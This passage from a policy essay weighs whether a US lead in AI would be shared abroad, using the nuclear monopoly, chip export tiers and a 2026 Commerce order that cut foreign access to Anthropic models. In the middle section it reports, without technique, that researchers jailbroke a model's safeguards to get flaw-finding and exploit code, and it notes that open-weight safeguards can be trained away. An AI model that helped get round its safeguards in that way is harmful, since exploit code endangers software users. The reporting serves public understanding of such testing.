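From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This is the closest historical parallel to the lead Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence. The United States began this period by dropping atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people, most of them civilians.

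After Japan surrendered, the United States didn't use the bomb to conquer anyone. Some people thought it should at least threaten to use it. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but instead of fighting, he supplied the city by air for almost a year. West Berlin stayed free, and in April 1949 the United States formally promised, through NATO, to defend much of Western Europe.

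The United States' restraint while it alone had nuclear weapons is weaker evidence than it looks of how it would use superintelligence. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. It could not have been confident of defeating the Soviet Union with them, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. A country whose superintelligence could disarm its rivals at little risk to itself would be more tempted to do so.

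The US nuclear monopoly also harmed some non-Americans. In 1946 the US Navy moved 167 people off Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands to test bombs there. The islanders had little choice, and Bikini still has no permanent population.

### An offer to Moscow and a closed door for London

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, Truman's delegate, proposed at the UN that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working.

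The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviets would have admitted inspectors and given up their own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons and the knowledge to make more. Stalin might have rejected any version of the plan, since he badly wanted a bomb. But a country leading in AI that promised to share control later would face the same objection.

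After the war, the United States treated Britain worse than Britain's wartime role had led it to expect. British scientists had worked on the American bomb project, and in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. In 1944 they also agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. But in August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement because it was secret.

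That October Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told colleagues that Britain must have its own bomb, with a Union Jack on it. By one participant's account, he did not want any successor to be talked at by an American secretary of state as he had just been. That is very close to a failure of Pettit's straight-talk test. In 1948 Britain gave up its right to veto American use of the bomb in return for limited technical exchanges. It tested its own bomb in Australia in 1952. Full cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Sputnik satellite had alarmed the US government.

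### Did the nuclear bargain work?

Aschenbrenner models his plan for sharing AI on the nuclear bargain that followed. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme for the United States to help other countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and research. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 to promote these uses and check that countries did not divert material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

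Parts of this bargain worked well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Many countries got research reactors and training for their scientists. But India used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes, to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The nuclear powers also still have their weapons, more than half a century after promising to negotiate them away.

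The timing of Eisenhower's offer is a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner. During its nuclear monopoly, the United States barred nuclear cooperation even with Britain. Eisenhower made his offer four years after the first Soviet test, when Washington was competing with Moscow for the friendship of newly independent countries, and the two superpowers later drafted the treaty together. The precedent is therefore evidence that a leader will share when it has a strong rival, but it is much weaker evidence that a leader will share after it has already won, which is when Aschenbrenner expects the offer.

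### Three classes of chip buyer

With AI chips, the United States again had a chance to decide how much of a powerful technology other countries could have. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups with different levels of access to advanced chips.

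| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, India and Brazil | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement with Washington |
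| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Almost none |

The caps were set in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. An entire middle-tier country would have been allowed 50,000 over three years, half as many as Elon Musk's company xAI had put in one Memphis data centre in 2024. Small orders did not count towards the cap, nor did purchases by vetted local companies, each of which could buy up to about 320,000 chips over two years. American cloud companies could also build data centres there, but each could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

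The Biden administration wanted the rule to stop smugglers, who were sending chips to China through third countries, and to keep the most powerful AI systems in places with good security. Anthropic supported the rule and asked for tighter limits on small orders.

But the tiers did not match America's alliances. Poland, Portugal and Greece are NATO members, yet they were in the same group as countries with no American defence commitment. Only ten of the EU's 27 members made the top tier. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and Poland and Switzerland also objected. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both stood to lose sales, criticised the rule too. Nvidia called it misguided and warned that it would weaken American competitiveness, and Microsoft argued that middle-tier countries would turn to China.

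The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, and that it had "stifled American innovation" (quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the administration's policy as non-enforcement, which might make the rule easier for a later president to revive.

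Middle-tier countries got their access back before the caps had affected most of them. But they had no vote on imposing or lifting the caps, and their complaints probably mattered less than those of the American companies that wanted to sell to them.

### Selling the whole stack

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took nearly the opposite approach, proposing to export American chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, so that those countries would not buy from China. Partners would have to help enforce the remaining export controls. If an ally sold China products that American firms were barred from selling there, the plan suggested using tariffs and American rules on foreign-made products to make it stop.

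An executive order issued the same day created the American AI Exports Program, which supported OpenAI's agreement with Chile. Groups of companies propose a "full-stack" package that includes chips, data storage, cloud services, models, security and applications for uses such as health or farming. They must name the countries they want to sell to. If the Commerce Department selects a package, federal agencies can support it with loans, guarantees, insurance and technical help. The companies must still obey export controls. In February 2026 the administration added a scheme to include partner countries' own leading AI firms in these packages.

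For a country short of money and engineers, this is a better offer than a cap. The country could get working systems sooner and on cheaper credit, and its own firms might get some of the work. But if it buys its chips, cloud services and models from one American group, switching would be expensive, and the order gives it no say in what happens if Washington later changes the export rules.

Nvidia markets much the same purchase under the name "sovereign AI". Since 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told governments that every country needs AI built on its own data and reflecting its own language and culture. In August 2025 Nvidia expected more than $20 billion in revenue from such projects that financial year. Huang has also campaigned against export controls, arguing that they push customers towards Chinese chips.

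In July 2026 Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) found that countries offered "sovereign AI" often remain dependent on their suppliers. How dependent they are varies with what they buy. If the United States stopped exports, chips in a data centre in Warsaw would keep running, and so would an open-weight model already stored there. But replacement chips would stop arriving, and a closed model that Poles reached over the internet could disappear the same evening, as two such models did in June 2026.

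### The order of 12 June

Until then, AI companies had mostly decided for themselves which foreigners could use their models. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model. Germany's cybersecurity agency could discuss it with Anthropic but had no direct access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that British financial institutions would get access next.

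On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). ACS's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* lists Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries among the recipients, along with NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. None of the countries on that list is in Africa or Latin America. People there could still benefit, because the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and some of those partners maintain software used worldwide.

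A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected defenders. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

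The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood it to be a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had gotten the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive told the government about the findings, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

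The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department applied this second power to all foreign nationals.

Lawyers doubted that the order was valid, because a foreign user of Fable 5 receives only the model's answers, never the model itself. Mayer Brown pointed to three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. It also pointed to a bill in Congress that would give Commerce the power it seemed to assume it already had. Commerce could have answered that foreigners might copy a model's abilities through distillation, but the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the same export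 rules exempt ordinary software that people can reverse-engineer. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block dangerous releases. But a ban by nationality does not fit the danger very well, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. If it is right, the order kept Fable 5 from Japanese and British defenders without keeping the technique from attackers.

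Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no exception for Britain. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, called this "simply cartoonish" and contrasted it with the administration's willingness to sell advanced chips to China (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). ENISA lost its invitation to join the programme (National Technology News, *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*), but some other partners kept Mythos Preview, which the order had not explicitly mentioned (Techzine, *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*). More than 100 American and allied security experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions (German Marshall Fund, *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*).

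### Who got back in, and on what terms

American organisations got access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all of them were American. Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

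Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised the US government early access to its most capable new models, a large allocation of computing power for official tests, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. According to a letter quoted in *Fable is Back*, by the blogger Alberto, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments. Foreign customers got the same model back, with slightly stricter filters, under an agreement that no foreign government had signed.

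The quick reversal is encouraging, since Britain waited twelve years for the United States to undo the McMahon Act. But foreigners were lucky that Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans, because this meant the shutdown hit American customers too. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 and there would have been less pressure to lift the ban. Export lawyers have already advised companies to map which of their users are foreign nationals, for example in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

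The government also kept some say over who gets new models. In late June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Its executives told WIRED that the company had sent the White House a list of proposed customers and received feedback (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). OpenAI planned to add some international partners the following week. In July The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported, citing CNBC, that such lists would now need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation was voluntary. Outsiders will find this hard to check because the White House does not plan to publish its framework for vetting models (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

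In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. The aim was to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the justification as "Because they're American companies". Britain regained early access to the models only because the administration changed its position again and dropped the request by 11 October, as reported in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

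### How far the precedents reach

Three cases are very few, and others would give a different impression. For example, the United States generously lets anyone in the world use its GPS satellites for free. It has also used the dollar's central place in banking to cut whole countries off from much of world trade.

Unlike AGI, nuclear weapons, chips and the AI models built so far could not do most human work. In each case, someone was also able to resist the US government. The Soviet Union built a bomb, Nvidia wanted foreign customers, and Anthropic had American users to satisfy. AGI could weaken such pressures, but it could also make generosity easier, because a country made rich by AGI would give up little by sharing medicines or older models.

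US policy also changes too quickly for one administration's conduct to show how the country will usually act. The government announced caps on chip exports to most of the world in January 2025 and abandoned them in May. In June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two models, then restored their access within three weeks. A health ministry that signs a ten-year contract for American AI now will depend on whoever wins the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032.

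## What people and governments outside the United States say and choose

More people abroad distrusted than trusted the US government to regulate AI, even before it cut foreigners off from two AI models in June 2026. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 37% of adults across 25 countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 48% did not. More trusted the EU (53% to 34%), and fewer trusted China (27% to 60%). A median of 55% trusted their own government, slightly more than trusted the EU, according to *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025).

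Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 and surveyed Americans separately, IT-Online reported. "Trust" here combines the answers "a lot" and "some", and "distrust" combines "not too much" and "none". Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) lists the answer options.

Trust in the United States varied widely by country. At least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted it, as did half or more in South Korea, Hungary, Indonesia and South Africa. People in 14 other countries, including most of the European ones, broadly distrusted it. Trust also varied with politics, and in Australia 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% on the left. In most countries, people who were excited about AI trusted the regulators more. Such optimism may partly explain the answers of Kenyans and Nigerians, who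 were also more likely than not to trust China.

People can trust a government to regulate AI well without agreeing to live under its power. A Kenyan might trust American officials to test medicines but still object if they decided which medicines Kenya could buy. Pew let respondents approve of every regulator on the list and did not ask them to choose between an American lead, a Chinese lead and a shared project.

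Opinion of the United States has since got worse. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. The United States was more popular than China in only six. In Canada, favourable views of the United States fell from 57% in 2023 to 33%, while favourable views of China rose from 14% to 44%. Across 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% thought the United States interfered a great deal or a fair amount in other countries' affairs, compared with 45% for China.

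Four of the six exceptions were India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea. All four are near China, and the first three have territorial disputes with it. In the Philippines, 81% called the United States a reliable partner and 42% said the same of China.

Disliking the United States has not made people prefer Chinese AI. Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and in 11 of them respondents saw China as the leader in AI, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. In Britain, 44% thought China was ahead and 26% the United States, Futurism reported. The best models are in fact American. When Public First asked whose models people trusted, they ranked their own country's first, then Japan's, with America's just behind. China's drew both strong trust and strong distrust, according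 to The Next Web.

### Europe prices its independence

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order, the European Commission set out its case against dependence in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). It says the EU relies on outsiders for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Three American companies hold over 70% of the EU's cloud market, and the EU makes only about 10% of the world's semiconductors. The Commission fears other governments will use this dependence against the EU. It wants Europe to be able to develop and control critical technologies, but rejects isolation and decoupling.

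Judges at the International Criminal Court have already lost access to electronic payments and other services after the United States imposed sanctions on court officials (Meyers 2026, *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*). The European Commission's main remedy is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would make governments assess the risk that a foreign power could switch off or spy on their cloud services. The Commission estimates that the act would shut non-EU firms out of only 1% to 10% of government cloud contracts.

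That would be fairly cheap. The Commission estimates the cost at €820 million to €4.4 billion and expects public authorities to save €21 billion to €61 billion over ten years, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. But a significant share of the savings would come from governments buying cloud services together, which they could also do with American suppliers. The Commission wants European firms to hold 30% of the market by 2035, up from 15%, but their share reaches only 17% in its most optimistic scenario.

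Full independence would cost far more, and estimates differ by a factor of twelve. Supporters of a complete European set of technologies put the cost at €300 billion, according to CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (2025). ITIF's *Pursuing digital sovereignty could cost Europe estimated trillions over 10 years* (2026) cites €3.6 trillion, about 2% of the EU's GDP every year for a decade. That estimate includes the cost of skilled workers and of the alternatives Europe would have to give up. Even the lower estimate is several times what the EU is likely to spend.

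Europe would also lose productivity if it made its companies buy worse tools. SUERF's *Europe's position in the global AI landscape* estimates that adopting AI and big-data analytics accounted for about 12% of productivity gains between 2019 and 2025, although the EU does not lead in developing AI. Meyers therefore recommends that Europe specialise in technologies that others can't do without. He argues that an unfriendly American administration currently has little reason to worry about Europe's response.

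### Beijing's charge of monopoly

China makes the charge of domination more directly. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned delegates, many from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Beijing also calls American export controls an attempt to preserve technological hegemony, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026).

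China published its 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same 2025 conference. The plan supports open-source AI, a central role for the UN, and help for developing countries with infrastructure and skills. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up, with headquarters in Shanghai. The organisation aims to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones (The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)).

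A government that is behind has an obvious reason to call for sharing. Beijing would gain influence if developing countries adopted its standards, and those countries might only have changed suppliers. China has restricted exports of rare earths when that suited it, so it does not object to export controls on principle. The ministry also did not explain in its announcement how members would vote. A founding member such as Laos should want to know that before assuming it will have more say in Shanghai than in Washington.

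But China's complaint can be true whatever its motives. An American lead large enough to satisfy Aschenbrenner would give the United States a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology, and a Brazilian official can agree with Li about that without trusting him.

### The countries in none of the meetings

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's advisory body on AI, examined which countries had a say in seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, all rich democracies, took part in every initiative, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. The report's recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, and a global fund to help poorer countries with computing power and training.

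In August 2025 the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue, and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, while most American allies voted yes. The panel can assess evidence but can't give orders to an AI company, so the United States wasn't opposing a loss of control over its own laboratories. The vote is a bad sign for anyone hoping that the United States would accept stronger international bodies once it was further ahead.

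Governments in the Global South have mostly asked for both access to AI and a say in how it is governed. In Paris in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent and data were scarcest. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the UN in 2024 that AI was becoming an oligopoly of knowledge, held by a few companies in even fewer countries. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy that year, and in Kigali in April 2025 African governments backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. These positions are compatible with a US lead in AI, but they require the United States to share more than it has offered.

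Britain belongs to almost every international group but still worries about being left out. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve purposes such as science and medicine while staying out of the hands of bad actors. Britain would also share its AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries.

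The compact would help most with safety and somewhat with giving other countries a say, since the G20 includes India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union. It does not cover what those countries would pay for AI or who would own it. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker, but Britain can broker a deal only if the main parties take part. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) makes the same point about the United States and China. Burnham's call for "elected governments" to shape AI's future may not help bring China in, since its government is not elected.

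### Data, labour and value

Decolonial scholars would say that most of these proposals do not address the worst part of the relationship. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compare the extraction of data with the way colonial powers took land and raw materials. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac applied a similar analysis to AI in *Decolonial AI* (2020).

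Their argument is most convincing when applied to the whole chain of production. AI companies train their models on text and images from around the world, usually without paying the people who made them. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a safety filter. The company then sells the product back to Kenya, while the profits, taxes and expertise accumulate in California. Each sale makes it harder for a Kenyan competitor to get started. Colonies exported cotton and bought back cloth, which was often cheap, on much the same terms.

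This pattern can persist even when the technology is open. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, warns that a few dominant firms can build open components into their own products and capture most of the value. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes a related fear that countries such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia will become "data mines" and testing grounds for someone else's strategy.

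But cheap foreign AI also does a lot of good. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI assistant in almost 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians who used it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the benefit went to Kenyan patients in the city where the labellers had worked. If Kenya had kept OpenAI out, those patients would have had worse care and there would probably still be no Kenyan rival.

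This rebuts the claim that the exchange leaves poor countries worse off, but not the complaint about who sets the terms, since a country can benefit from a deal even if the other side gets nearly all the gains. And if AGI made foreign labour and data unnecessary, Kenyan data labellers could no longer bargain for better terms by threatening to withhold their work.

### Buying from both sides

Governments' purchases are a better guide to their priorities than their statements at summits. The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, in late June 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). That same month, the Commission published its case against dependence and Washington barred Europeans from two American models. France objected to joining at first, while Japan and South Korea were already members.

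The Gulf states have gone further in working with both the United States and China. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have agreed to joint ventures in which American companies build data centres there with advanced American chips. The Emirati company G42 had to give up Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments to get closer to American suppliers. Yet Emirati researchers built K2 Think, a reasoning model released in 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen and ran it on chips from the American firm Cerebras. Huawei has a cloud region in Riyadh, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has run DeepSeek's models in its own data centre.

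Kazakhstan has perhaps hedged most openly between the United States and China. It signed Pax Silica, joined the Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai and is one of OpenAI's education partners. Washington may not allow this for long. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, quoted by Brookings, warning that members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The draft doesn't name China, so it could also cover a project by Japan and Europe. Nobody outside the department knows whether it planned to send the letter. If it did, countries would lose some of the freedom that makes dealing with both powers attractive.

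Brookings argues that middle powers should keep alternatives at the layers of AI where a cut-off would hurt most and depend on others elsewhere, rather than pick a side or try to make everything themselves. It recommends concentrating on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care who controls the supplier and may pay more for one they trust. European public authorities already spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services. If they, Japan and South Korea promised to buy some of one another's AI, companies could borrow against those orders to build it.

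This is more realistic than self-sufficiency. In an earlier Brookings report, *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026), Tanner, Kerry and colleagues consider self-sufficiency nearly impossible because no country controls all the minerals, chips, data centres and models involved. They disclose that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings. These companies would lose sales if countries tried to become self-sufficient, but the conclusion still seems right, since Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings wants to build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

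The timetable is a bigger weakness. Noetra expects its main robotics model around 2030, and Europe's first very large AI data centres will not open until about mid-2028. If Amodei is right about how soon transformative AI will arrive, both could be too late. Middle powers are also counting on their factories' data to give them an advantage, but AGI might learn the same work without those data.

### Open weights as a way out

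Many countries already have an alternative to closed American AI in open-weight models, many of them Chinese. By early 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models from the platform Hugging Face 818 million times, compared with 601 million for American models and 141 million for European ones, according to the earlier Brookings report. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one developer can download a model repeatedly and most downloads never become products. Closed models still account for about 70% of use.

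The case for relying on open weights is strong. A hospital in Jakarta with its own copy of a model can't be cut off from it, can adapt it to local languages and laws, and can keep patients' data in the building. Singapore's SEA-LION project is an example of such adaptation. It began partly to avoid what its makers saw as a "West Coast American bias", and has since released a version built on Qwen.

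A small downloaded model runs on a laptop, but serving a whole country with a large one takes data centres full of chips, and most of those chips are subject to American export law. Belli adds that a country without people who can modify and check an open model remains passively dependent on its makers. A stock of chips and a few hundred good engineers would therefore do more for a country's freedom than another declaration of sovereignty.

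Misuse is harder to deal with. A company can cut off a criminal who uses its closed model, but it can't recall weights from someone who has downloaded them, and users can train the safeguards away. The danger grows as models become more capable. Weights that helped Indonesia defend its banks could help someone else attack Kenya's, and a model good enough to free every country from American power might also help a small group make a biological weapon. Governments could reasonably want open weights for most purposes and still oppose publishing the most dangerous models.

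The lag between open models and the best closed ones matters most for AGI. *The great AI game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, argues that smaller countries stay near the frontier mainly because open models catch up within months. It also predicts that companies will fight harder to stop others from copying their best work. A six-month-old model is good enough to translate a tax form or read an X-ray, but it might be useless against a superintelligence that had spent those six months improving itself. Chinese companies would have little reason to give away a model that could match such a superintelligence.
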